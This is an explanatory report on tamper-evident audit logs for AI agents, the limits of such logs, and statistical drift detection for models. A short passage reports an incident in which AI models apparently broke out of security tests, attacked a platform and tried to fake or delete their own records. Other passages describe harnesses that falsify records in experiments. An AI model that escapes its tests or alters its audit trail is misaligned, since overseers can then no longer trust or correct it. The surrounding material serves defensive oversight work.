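A mismatched hash looks the same whether the cause is fraud or a faulty memory chip. If the retailer has only one log, a flipped bit could leave it unable to prove anything about the affected entry. The retailer would be wise to keep a second log on separate hardware. It also needs a written procedure for closing a damaged log and starting a new one, with the last good checkpoint as the first entry.

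### Two designs for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to agents. It combines a hash chain with Merkle trees, one for every 100 entries. For each batch, it then uses a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, to publish a hash that commits to the batch. This step, called anchoring, puts the hash where the operator cannot alter it.

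To see what each layer contributes, they generated artificial logs of up to 10,000 agent actions and tampered with the longest in ten places, including the last two entries. These are the shares of attacks that each version detected:

| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
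| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a different log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms, and a plain log without hashes detected nothing. The chain's figures are 90% because it missed changes in one place in ten, the final entry, which has no later entry to reveal them. The trees detected changes there because the software had already closed the last batch. In a running system, entries in an unfinished batch would still be open to undetected changes.

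These results mostly confirm that the software works as expected from the mathematics. They don't measure how often the recorder would catch a real attacker, who might take over the machine before a batch closes or persuade someone not to check.

The overhead measurements are more informative. The full system used a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an action, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Most of the extra space came from a more detailed record format, and the hashes and batch data added only 36 bytes. About one action in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background. None of these delays matters much for an agent that waits seconds for a language model. At the storage price assumed earlier, 240 extra bytes for each of the retailer's 20 million monthly entries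 would add about ten cents to the monthly bill for every month of logs it keeps.

The recorder can also encrypt each action's content with a separate key. An auditor investigating three of 1,000 actions receives three keys and cannot read the other actions. The operator can erase personal data by destroying keys, which leaves the hashes intact, but has to destroy the batch key from which the software derives the individual keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy data protection law.

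Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Agents submit their actions to Zhang's program, PunkGo, which checks the agents' permissions, holds risky actions for human approval and records accepted actions in a log structured as a Merkle tree.

On a desktop computer, recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. Zhang edited the third entry of a five-entry test log directly in the database, bypassing the program. The recomputed hash no longer matched, and the inclusion proof failed. A separate verifier accepted all ten proofs from an untouched log.

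That edit failed because the test still had the original top hash. Zhang acknowledges that somebody with full control of the computer could stop the program, change the database and rebuild the whole tree. PunkGo does not yet send its checkpoints anywhere else, though it exports them in a standard format that would allow this. It therefore protects a computer's owner from untrusted agents but would not protect an auditor from the retailer.

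It would also need faster proofs. At 10,000 entries, a proof was only 448 bytes, but the program took 19 milliseconds to produce it because it first loaded every hash in the tree. Zhang tried a test with 100,000 entries and found it impractical. The program may be fast enough for personal use, at up to a few thousand actions a day, but the retailer would pass 10,000 entries in about 22 minutes.

### Where to send the checkpoints

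A checkpoint protects the log only once the operator can no longer alter that checkpoint. The operator can lock it in write-once storage, have an outside authority timestamp it, show it to witnesses or anchor it in a blockchain. The delays below are typical values, not measurements.

| Method | Whom the auditor has to trust | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage company and whoever controls the account | Almost none | Ordinary storage, but mistakes stay until the lock expires |
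| Trusted timestamp (RFC 3161) | The timestamping authority | Seconds after each request | Low |
| Witnessed log | Enough witnesses not to collude | Seconds to minutes | Low per entry, but someone has to run the witnesses |
| Blockchain anchoring | The blockchain's continued operation | Seconds to an hour | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per checkpoint |

Under RFC 3161, an internet standard for timestamps, the operator sends a hash of the data to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the data existed by then, and the authority never sees the data. But the authority will sign any hash it receives, so the retailer could have two versions of the log timestamped on the same evening and decide months later which one to show. Witnesses prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the previous one.

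With any of these methods, the operator has to decide how often to send a checkpoint. If the retailer sends one every hour, an engineer who notices an unapproved payment at 14:10 has until 15:00 to rewrite the log. Pangea, which sells tamper-evident logging, describes publishing a top hash to a public ledger after an hour or 10,000 events, whichever comes first. Schneier and Kelsey advised setting the interval according to how often one expects a break-in. If the operator itself may want to hide something, the interval should be shorter than the time it would need to notice a problem and react. Someone outside also has to watch for late checkpoints, since the operator can delay them.

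The price of anchoring depends on the number of checkpoints, not the number of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated fees from the computation needed on a test network. One checkpoint would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about $0.0023 on a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches. For the retailer, anchoring every 100 entries would cost about $459 a month on layer 2 and $1.4 million on Ethereum. Anchoring every hour would cost $1.65 a month on layer 2 and about $5,000 on Ethereum. Fees change constantly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

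The best argument for a blockchain is that it can help resolve disputes between strangers. Suppose the retailer's agent asks a courier company's agent to collect a dishwasher, and the courier later denies receiving the request. If the companies never agreed on a timestamping authority or a set of witnesses, each can object to the other's choice. A public blockchain belongs to neither company, and its record remains available if one of them goes out of business.

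Bindschaedler and colleagues say that, of the versions they tested, only the one with anchoring lets a neutral outsider verify the record. However, they compared it only with versions of their own recorder that had layers removed, not with timestamps or witnessed logs. They accept that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and they think a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the two sides have already agreed on an auditor.

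Companies that use a blockchain still have to agree on some things. The courier has to know which blockchain account belongs to the retailer. Otherwise, the retailer could anchor two different logs from two accounts and mention only the more convenient one. The companies also have to agree on how to keep the log itself, because the blockchain holds only hashes. If the retailer loses the log, the hashes prove that it existed but not what it contained.

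Zhang rejects blockchains for agents on a personal computer because a single user only has to protect the record from their own agents. Blockchains are designed to help organisations that distrust each other agree on a record, and they need several machines and a network connection. This is a good argument against keeping the whole log on a blockchain, but a weaker one against publishing an occasional checkpoint there, because Zhang's own design can't expose a split view unless checkpoints are published somewhere outside.

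The retailer already has an auditor and a bank that are independent of each other. If both agreed to act as witnesses, and anyone relying on the log required both signatures, the retailer would have little need for a blockchain. Anchoring would become more useful if the retailer's agents began to deal regularly with companies it has no contract with.

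## What a tamper-evident log cannot prove

Suppose the retailer's auditor and bank countersign every checkpoint, and every proof the auditor requests is correct. The auditor can then rule out later changes to the entries covered by those checkpoints, but an unapproved refund could still be missing from the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their agent recorder.

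### Events that nobody logged

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a log alone cannot show whether it is complete. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. If it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log, the entries, hashes and checkpoints are the same as if it had sent only two, so the auditor cannot use them to tell which happened. One proven breach disproves the claim that every email had approval, but to confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record that the agent's own team does not write and that would have shown any breach.

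In Zhao's worked example, a firm's signed agent log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. Zhao withholds a verdict on it until another record identifies the sender.

Numbering events makes some omissions visible. If the gateway numbers each claim on arrival and the log jumps from 5,118 to 5,120, claim 5,119 is missing. Events must be numbered before any can be lost, because a logger that numbers entries as it writes them leaves no gap when it drops an event. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested such a counter in simulations. Its 95% intervals contained the true number of actions 94.4% of the time when records disappeared one at a time, but only 0.2% of the time when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway and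 so received no number.

The logger can also write a heartbeat, an entry that appears at fixed intervals even when nothing happens, such as "running, 4,812 events today" every minute. Without heartbeats, a quiet night and a crashed logger look the same. But a logger with a programming error can write every heartbeat on time and still skip every goodwill credit.

Reconciliation compares the log with a count that someone else keeps. The retailer's model provider charges for each call. If the monthly bill covers 8,000,000 calls and the log contains 7,992,000, the auditor has 8,000 calls to investigate. The provider has a financial reason to count every call, and the retailer has a reason to dispute any call it did not make. The bill would not show a payment that ordinary software made without calling the model, so the auditor still needs the bank's list of payments.

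An auditor can also plant test transactions and check that they appear in the log. Suppose the log drops 1% of entries at random. The chance that 300 planted entries all survive is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test detects the problem about 95% of the time. If the log drops only one entry in 1,000, the same test detects it about 26% of the time, and the auditor would need 2,995 planted entries to reach 95%.

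This calculation assumes that losses are random. If a fault drops only goodwill credits, planting ordinary refunds will not reveal it, whether the auditor plants 300 or 3,000. The auditor could plant goodwill credits too, but only after learning that they exist. Losses may also come in blocks. An outage that stops logging for 1% of a 30-day month lasts about seven hours, and 300 claims planted in one afternoon would probably miss it. If the auditor spaces them evenly over the month, one arrives every 2.4 hours, so about three fall within the outage. The test claims should also look ordinary, and the team that runs the log should not know which claims are tests.

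When no outside count covers every action, auditors can estimate the total from the overlap between incomplete records. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose the agent's activity logs contain 800 actions, the final state of the database shows traces of 500, and 400 appear in both. The logs contain 400 of the 500 actions visible in the database, or 80%. If they also contain 80% of all actions, the total is 800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000. The two records together contain 900, so about 100 actions left no trace in either.

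Theodoro tested this by replaying agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded the logs. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to just under the 90% target. The method assumes that actions missing from the activity logs are as visible in the database as the logged ones. In simulations where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show, the intervals contained the true count only 19% of the time, and an auditor could not have detected the problem from the results.

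### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as it protects a true one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, usually also writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's record, then made the harness leave a model reply out of the record in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence to it in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28.

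Careful reading is a weak way to detect altered records. Researchers altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

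Each fact is best taken from the system where it happens. In run R-48213, the approval queue recorded employee 218's approval and created the code that the payment agent had to quote. If the refund agent had written that entry itself, the auditor's only evidence of the approval would be the agent's own claim.

In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation before an email went out, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, held no permission for that email. The firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment, so the email breached the policy despite the confirmation.

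Even a separate, accurate system records only what reaches it. The approval queue can show that employee 218 clicked "approve" for €740, but not whether the employee looked at the photos or whether the photos were genuine.

### A missing tail

If a log loses its newest entries, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds $450 just before a crash erases the database's last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain still passes verification, but it has no record of the refund.

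Shaw studied a service that decides whether an agent may use a tool. It saves each decision to disk before sending the answer. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error, and the agent's software either blocks the action or allows it, depending on the operator's settings. If the software allows the action, it also writes a "gap marker", an entry recording that the action ran without a decision.

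Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks, during 70 runs with 155,946 requests. The log contained every decision the service returned. For comparison, Shaw set the database to confirm writes before they reached the disk. In five runs with database crashes, this version lost seven decisions that the agent's software had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

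The safer design is slower. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second. Even with eight decisions per run, the retailer's one million monthly runs would average about three decisions a second. Shaw did not test power failures.

Saving a decision before acting on it can also produce records of actions that never happened. In the main tests, 287 decisions reached the log even though the agent's software received no answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the software's deadline. An auditor should therefore match logged decisions to payments before counting them as refunds.

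Saving to disk does not stop an administrator from deleting the newest entries, known as a truncation attack. Only records outside the administrator's control can reveal this, such as the gateway's numbers or a recent checkpoint. The auditor could also receive a copy of each heartbeat, which would show how many events the log contained a minute before the deletion.

### Stolen signing keys

A thief who copies the log's private key can sign a false checkpoint that looks exactly like a real one. The retailer can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the server could still use the device to sign false checkpoints, but only until the retailer removed the intruder's access.

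A threshold signature divides the power to sign among several key holders. Suppose any two of three shares can produce a signature, and each share has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If all three shares are in the same cloud account, one break-in could expose them all, and the chance is back to 5%. Brömme (2026) warns in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an organisation may manage several shares within one compromised environment.

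Checkpoints that witnesses received before the key was stolen remain useful, because the thief cannot replace the witnesses' copies. The retailer therefore has to work out when someone could first have copied the key. If it discovers in June that an intruder had access from 20 April, signatures made after that date prove little unless a witness independently confirmed them.

### When the system writes its own log

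According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log. This protects the log from the agent's tools, but the software could still alter it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

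Faults can distort such records even when no one intends to deceive. In 19 of its 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected tool calls and recorded neither the requests nor the rejections, though each record still looked complete.

Agents may also try to change the evidence. Brömme cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of internal security tests and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators documented agents' attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the record.

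Security standards already require separation in other computer systems. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One divides duties between people or roles, and the other protects audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion. For the retailer, this means the refund agent can send events to the logger but cannot edit stored entries, and the engineers who maintain the agent do not administer the log.

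Dai and colleagues built a version of this for coding agents. One program recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, while another recorded the processes the harness started and the files it changed. In one set of tests, the harness's only network connection ran through the traffic recorder, and the harness could not write to the resulting ledger. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record, looking for anything that appeared in only one of them.

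This comparison found all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with rules fixed beforehand and a model from another company, it found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed content raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Recording both the conversation and the actions proved important. In 11 runs, the researchers made the harness change a failed software test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the conversation record. The conversation record contained the false result, but the process record contained the original failure code.

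The operator could still rewrite the ledger if it controls the computer that stores it. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. The retailer's auditor could ask for the same comparison if the model provider keeps its copies long enough.

A separate logger also helps only where it is present. In 2026, outside testers found that a leading AI developer's monitoring of its own agents did not cover everything, and the developer then extended it.

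### What trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs add

The retailer could run its logger in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor. The chip would issue a signed statement identifying the logging program, and the program could sign entries with a key that administrators cannot read. This setup makes it harder to steal the key or secretly replace the logger. It does not help with events that never reach the logger, and an administrator can still switch the machine off.

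Running a language model in a confidential computing environment lets an auditor check which weights it loaded, but slows the model by an amount that depends on the hardware and settings. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4% to 8% lower throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported delays about 21% longer for one model and 27% to 30% longer for another. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology.

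Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer don't require trusting the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof also hides secrets such as the weights. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The hardware and methods differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but proving has clearly become much faster.

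Sable's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. At that price, proving one request of that length for each of the retailer's 1,040 large payments in March would cost about $67, and proving eight million would cost about $512,000.

Sable proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so the retailer would have to use that version for real claims. That version's first choice of token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and enough of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system for models whose weights are already public.

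Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400 billion parameters. But by default, each proof checks only one token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per graphics chip at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-chip server needs to process the prompt.

Checking only part of the computation takes less work. Song's design checks random samples of a provider's normal calculations, so the provider does not have to switch to a whole-number version. Its default guarantee applies only when at least half of the computing work or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and increase the work about 6.6 times. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another partial check, which took 5.8 milliseconds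 to commit to the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

Proofs are most useful when the auditor doubts which model ran. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as technically feasible with current methods. Proofs are less useful for the retailer's €500 rule, because a valid proof could show that the right model proposed a €740 refund but not that an employee approved it. Song also explicitly excludes the accuracy of results from outside tools, so a proof would not reveal a wrong price from the order database.

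### Permanent records and the right to erasure

A permanent log can conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Suppose customer 7731 asks the retailer to erase the dishwasher claim. The retailer can delete the text, but the Merkle tree still needs the entry's hash. As with hashed phone numbers, anyone who knows the rest of the entry could find the amount by hashing the entry with each possible amount until the result matches.

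The retailer can prevent this by combining each entry with a salt, a long random number, before hashing it:

commitment = H(salt, entry)

An auditor can check an entry against its commitment as long as the retailer keeps the entry and the salt. Once the retailer deletes both, anyone trying to guess the entry would also have to guess the salt, and a 128-bit salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Each entry needs its own salt, because deleting a shared one would make the other entries impossible to check.

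If copies of the text will be kept in backups or by other companies, the retailer can first encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key. Destroying customer 7731's key then makes every copy of that customer's entries unreadable, provided nobody has kept the key. The hashes must cover the encrypted text so that they still match after the key is destroyed. Some entries concern two people, such as customer 7731 and employee 218, so the retailer should encrypt each person's details with a separate key.

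Brömme's "black box" design, named after an aircraft's flight recorder, keeps the content of an agent's messages, approvals and tool calls in the organisation's own storage. Software converts each selected event to a standard format, because "€740" and "€740.00" would otherwise produce different hashes for the same amount. It then hashes the event and anchors only the hash on a blockchain or with another outside service.

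The organisation can immediately anchor approvals and payments and combine routine messages into batches. A separate program can regularly recheck the stored originals and anchor its own reports. Brömme has not tested the design and acknowledges that a compromised logger could replace an event with a harmless one before hashing it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 and made very few changes in the final version, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the GDPR. They treat personal data as personal data even when it is encrypted or converted to a salted or keyed hash. After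 the organisation deletes the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, unless the secret has leaked or someone has broken the algorithm.

In its guidelines, the EDPB gives somewhat mixed advice about hashes. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain even in encrypted or hashed form, but elsewhere accepts a keyed hash or a commitment where some record on the blockchain is necessary. It also recommends other tools when an organisation does not need a blockchain's strong integrity, which is another reason for the retailer to use its auditor and bank as witnesses. Some of its advice does not cover blockchains run by and for a single organisation, but the GDPR still applies to any personal data in the retailer's log.

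The bank may also have to delay erasure. The EDPB notes that EU money-laundering rules require the organisations they cover to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. The bank might therefore have to keep part of a customer's record while deleting the rest.

Deletion can remove evidence of a breach as well as personal data. The retailer should log each erasure with the date, the legal reason and the person who authorised it. It could keep the amount and approval status if these no longer identify anyone. If the keys for 30 of March's 40 unapproved payments are missing, the auditor should ask to see the 30 erasure requests.

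### Giving auditors access to confidential logs

To test the €500 rule, an auditor needs the amount, the payment time and the approval record, but usually not the customer's name. If the retailer makes a separate salted commitment for each field, it can reveal those three fields and supply only the commitments for the others. The auditor can then recompute the entry's hash to check that the revealed fields match the logged entry. The auditor should choose which entries to open, and do so after the retailer has sent out a checkpoint, so that the retailer cannot tailor the log to the selection.

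Hidden fields limit what the auditor can test. Without names, the auditor cannot tell whether two €740 refunds went to the same customer by mistake. The retailer could replace each name with a code that stays the same throughout the audit, and let a second person check a few codes against the real names.

The auditor has to read the full text to answer some questions, such as whether the agent understood a complaint. The retailer can provide those entries under a confidentiality agreement, on a computer that does not allow copying, and record which ones the auditor opens. That access record needs the same protection as the rest of the log, since someone may later need to check whether the auditor opened the claim with the missing approval.

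## Detecting drift in data and predictions

A model can get worse even when its log is accurate and complete. The bank's credit model estimates an applicant's risk from patterns in old loans, and those patterns can weaken while the manifest stays the same and every control works. To detect this, the bank has to compare recent applicants, estimates and repayments with a baseline, usually the model's training data.

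### Four kinds of change

Suppose that when the bank trained its model, 20% of applicants had high debts. Of the borrowers with high debts, 20% defaulted (failed to repay), compared with 5% of the others, which makes 8% overall. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the bank lends to everyone, and that the model looks only at debt and has learned both rates exactly. The next year could differ in several ways:

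| | Applicants with high debts | Default rate, low debts | Default rate, high debts | Default rate, everyone | Model's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Data drift | 40% | 5% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Label shift | 21.3% | 7.6% | 28.2% | 12% | 8.2% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 10% | 20% | 12% | 8% |

Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. For example, a lender's model may estimate a 5% risk of default for applicants with low debts and 20% for those with high debts. If the share of applicants with high debts doubles but each group repays as before, the estimates are still right, yet a test of the inputs would raise an alarm. Data drift does harm when it brings in kinds of applicants that were rare in the training data.

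Output drift is a change in the distribution of the model's estimates, such as the rise in the average from 8% to 11%. The bank can measure it the same day, without waiting for repayments. But a good model's estimates should change when riskier people apply, so output drift alone isn't a sign of failure.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. If energy prices rise and twice as many low-debt borrowers default, the applicants look the same and the model gives the same estimates, which are now wrong. Auditors can detect this only by comparing the estimates with actual repayments, because tests of the inputs or outputs alone would show no change.

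Under label shift, the share of each outcome changes, but the characteristics of people with a given outcome stay the same. In the example, a recession raises defaults from 8% to 12%, but half of the defaulters still have high debts. The share of high-debt applicants rises by only 1.3 percentage points, which the bank could easily overlook, even though both of the model's estimates are now roughly a third too low.

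Real data aren't labeled with the type of drift they contain. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their estimated probabilities no longer matched the defaults. Applying the same adjustment to every borrower removed most of the mismatch.

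Label shift would produce this pattern. If it were the only cause, the lender could multiply each borrower's odds of default by 1.64, the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, which would raise an estimated default probability of 10% to 15.4%. But Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to identify the cause. When they artificially changed the relation between inputs and defaults, their checks responded only to the larger changes, so subtler concept drift may also have been present.

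### The Population Stability Index

Banks have long measured data drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI). The bank divides a feature, such as the ratio of debt payments to income, into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Here *e* is the expected share of cases in a bin, taken from the baseline, *a* is the actual share among recent cases, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank sets the boundaries so that each of five bins holds 20% of the training cases, and this month's applicants have higher debts:

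| Bin | Expected | Actual | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* / *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest debts | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Low | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest debts | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.135** |

A rise and a fall both add to the total, so they can't cancel out, but this also means the PSI doesn't show the direction of a shift. If the actual shares were 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the result would also be 0.135, even though applicants would have become safer. An empty bin makes the logarithm infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

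*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 is usually read as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and above 0.25 as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2. Neither upper cut-off was calculated from the consequences of a wrong estimate.

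The PSI can change a lot in a year. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed system for assessing credit risk, compared loans with a baseline from 2007 to 2016. The PSI for the share of their credit-card limits that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018, so this feature went from "stable" to "substantial change" between two annual reviews. Most of the other features stayed below 0.1. The paper notes that these figures alone don't show that the model got worse.

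ETSI is less careful in its second worked example, where the conformity status depends on the PSI. A fictional company, ACME Retail Analytics, forecasts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. Software calculates the PSI daily and whenever a new version goes live, with a limit of 0.20. The report for the first week of August 2025 gives a value of 0.27, after three days in a row above the limit. The system's status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update its input scaling.

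That report omits the number of cases behind the 0.27 and the forecast error. The error would be easy to calculate, because the shop knows each week's real sales as soon as the week is over. If the forecasts were still good, ACME would be retraining a working model. Someone should also check the data before retraining, because if the 0.27 came from a fault, such as a supplier sending prices in cents instead of euros, retraining would fit the model to the faulty data.

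### How much drift chance produces

Even if nothing has changed, two samples rarely fall into the bins in the same proportions, so the PSI is usually above zero. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses a known approximation for how large it gets by chance. With *B* bins, *n* recent cases and *m* baseline cases, the PSI divided by (1/*n* + 1/*m*) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom. The average of that distribution is *B* − 1, so with a very large baseline the average PSI is about (*B* − 1)/*n*. For ten bins and 50 recent cases, that is 9/50, or 0.18.

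| Recent cases (ten bins, very large baseline) | Average PSI with no drift | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |

A small branch with 50 applicants a week would therefore see "small" drift most weeks and "substantial" drift quite often, even if its customers had not changed. With 10,000 applicants, a PSI of 0.05 is far too large to be chance, yet the usual cut-offs class it as stable. The *Critical review* reports that the statisticians Yurdakul and Naranjo argued for limits that depend on the sample size and the number of bins. Such limits help detect whether anything changed, but auditors still have to judge whether the change is big enough to matter, which is harder than detecting it when samples are large.

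Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing every day's batch from the same unchanging data, so any alarm was false. With ten bins and a limit of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records, and on 29 days when it had 100. The average fell to 12.2 days with 150 records and 1.6 with 200. With 300 or more records, there were practically no false alarms.

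### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test takes sample size into account. It calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and raises an alarm if that probability is below a chosen level, often 5%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples on one numerical feature. For every possible value, it compares the share of cases at or below that value in each sample, then takes the largest gap. In the debt example, the running totals are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% in the baseline and 10%, 25%, 45%, 70% and 100% this month, so the largest gap at the bin boundaries is 15 points. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes. With a baseline of 10,000 cases, the threshold is 19 points for 50 recent applicants and 10 points for 200, so a 15-point gap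 would raise an alarm only with the larger sample.

Testing features one at a time can miss a change in how they go together. If low earners start asking for the large loans and high earners for the small ones, incomes and loan amounts may each look the same as before. A kernel two-sample test compares whole cases instead. A formula called a kernel gives each pair of cases a similarity score, close to 1 for near-identical applicants and close to 0 for very different ones. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is in its squared form:

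MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the recent cases − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, the result is 0.62 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.12. To check whether chance could easily produce a result this large, the software repeatedly splits all the cases at random into two new groups and recalculates. If only 9 of 999 random splits give 0.12 or more, the *p*-value, which is the estimated probability of getting a result at least this large by chance, is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

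The kernel determines which differences the test is sensitive to, and a poor choice can make it miss nearly all drift. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the census records by up to 20 years, MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also gave fewer than one false alarm in 30 days. A single test at the 5% level should average 1.5 over that period, so a bank shouldn't expect such a low rate with its own data.

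### Tests for a stream of results

Testing in batches is awkward when results arrive every day and nobody knows when a problem will start. Suppose the bank also uses a model to read incomes from scanned payslips. Employees check 1,000 of its readings a day and normally find 5% wrong. A set of bad scans could explain one day at 8%, but not a week. A sequential method adds up the evidence from day to day.

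The oldest common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + today's error rate − normal rate − slack)

The slack is an allowance for ordinary variation, typically half the change that the operator wants to catch. Suppose the bank sets it at 1.5 points and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 5 points. If the error rate goes from 5% to 8%, each day adds 8 − 5 − 1.5 = 1.5 points:

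| Day | Error rate | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8% | 6.0, alarm |

A simple rule that triggers an alarm only when a single day's rate exceeds 10% might never trigger one. The example leaves out noise, which matters if the bank checks fewer readings. With 100 checks a day, chance commonly moves the daily rate up or down by two percentage points, so the bank would have to raise the limit, which would delay the alarm.

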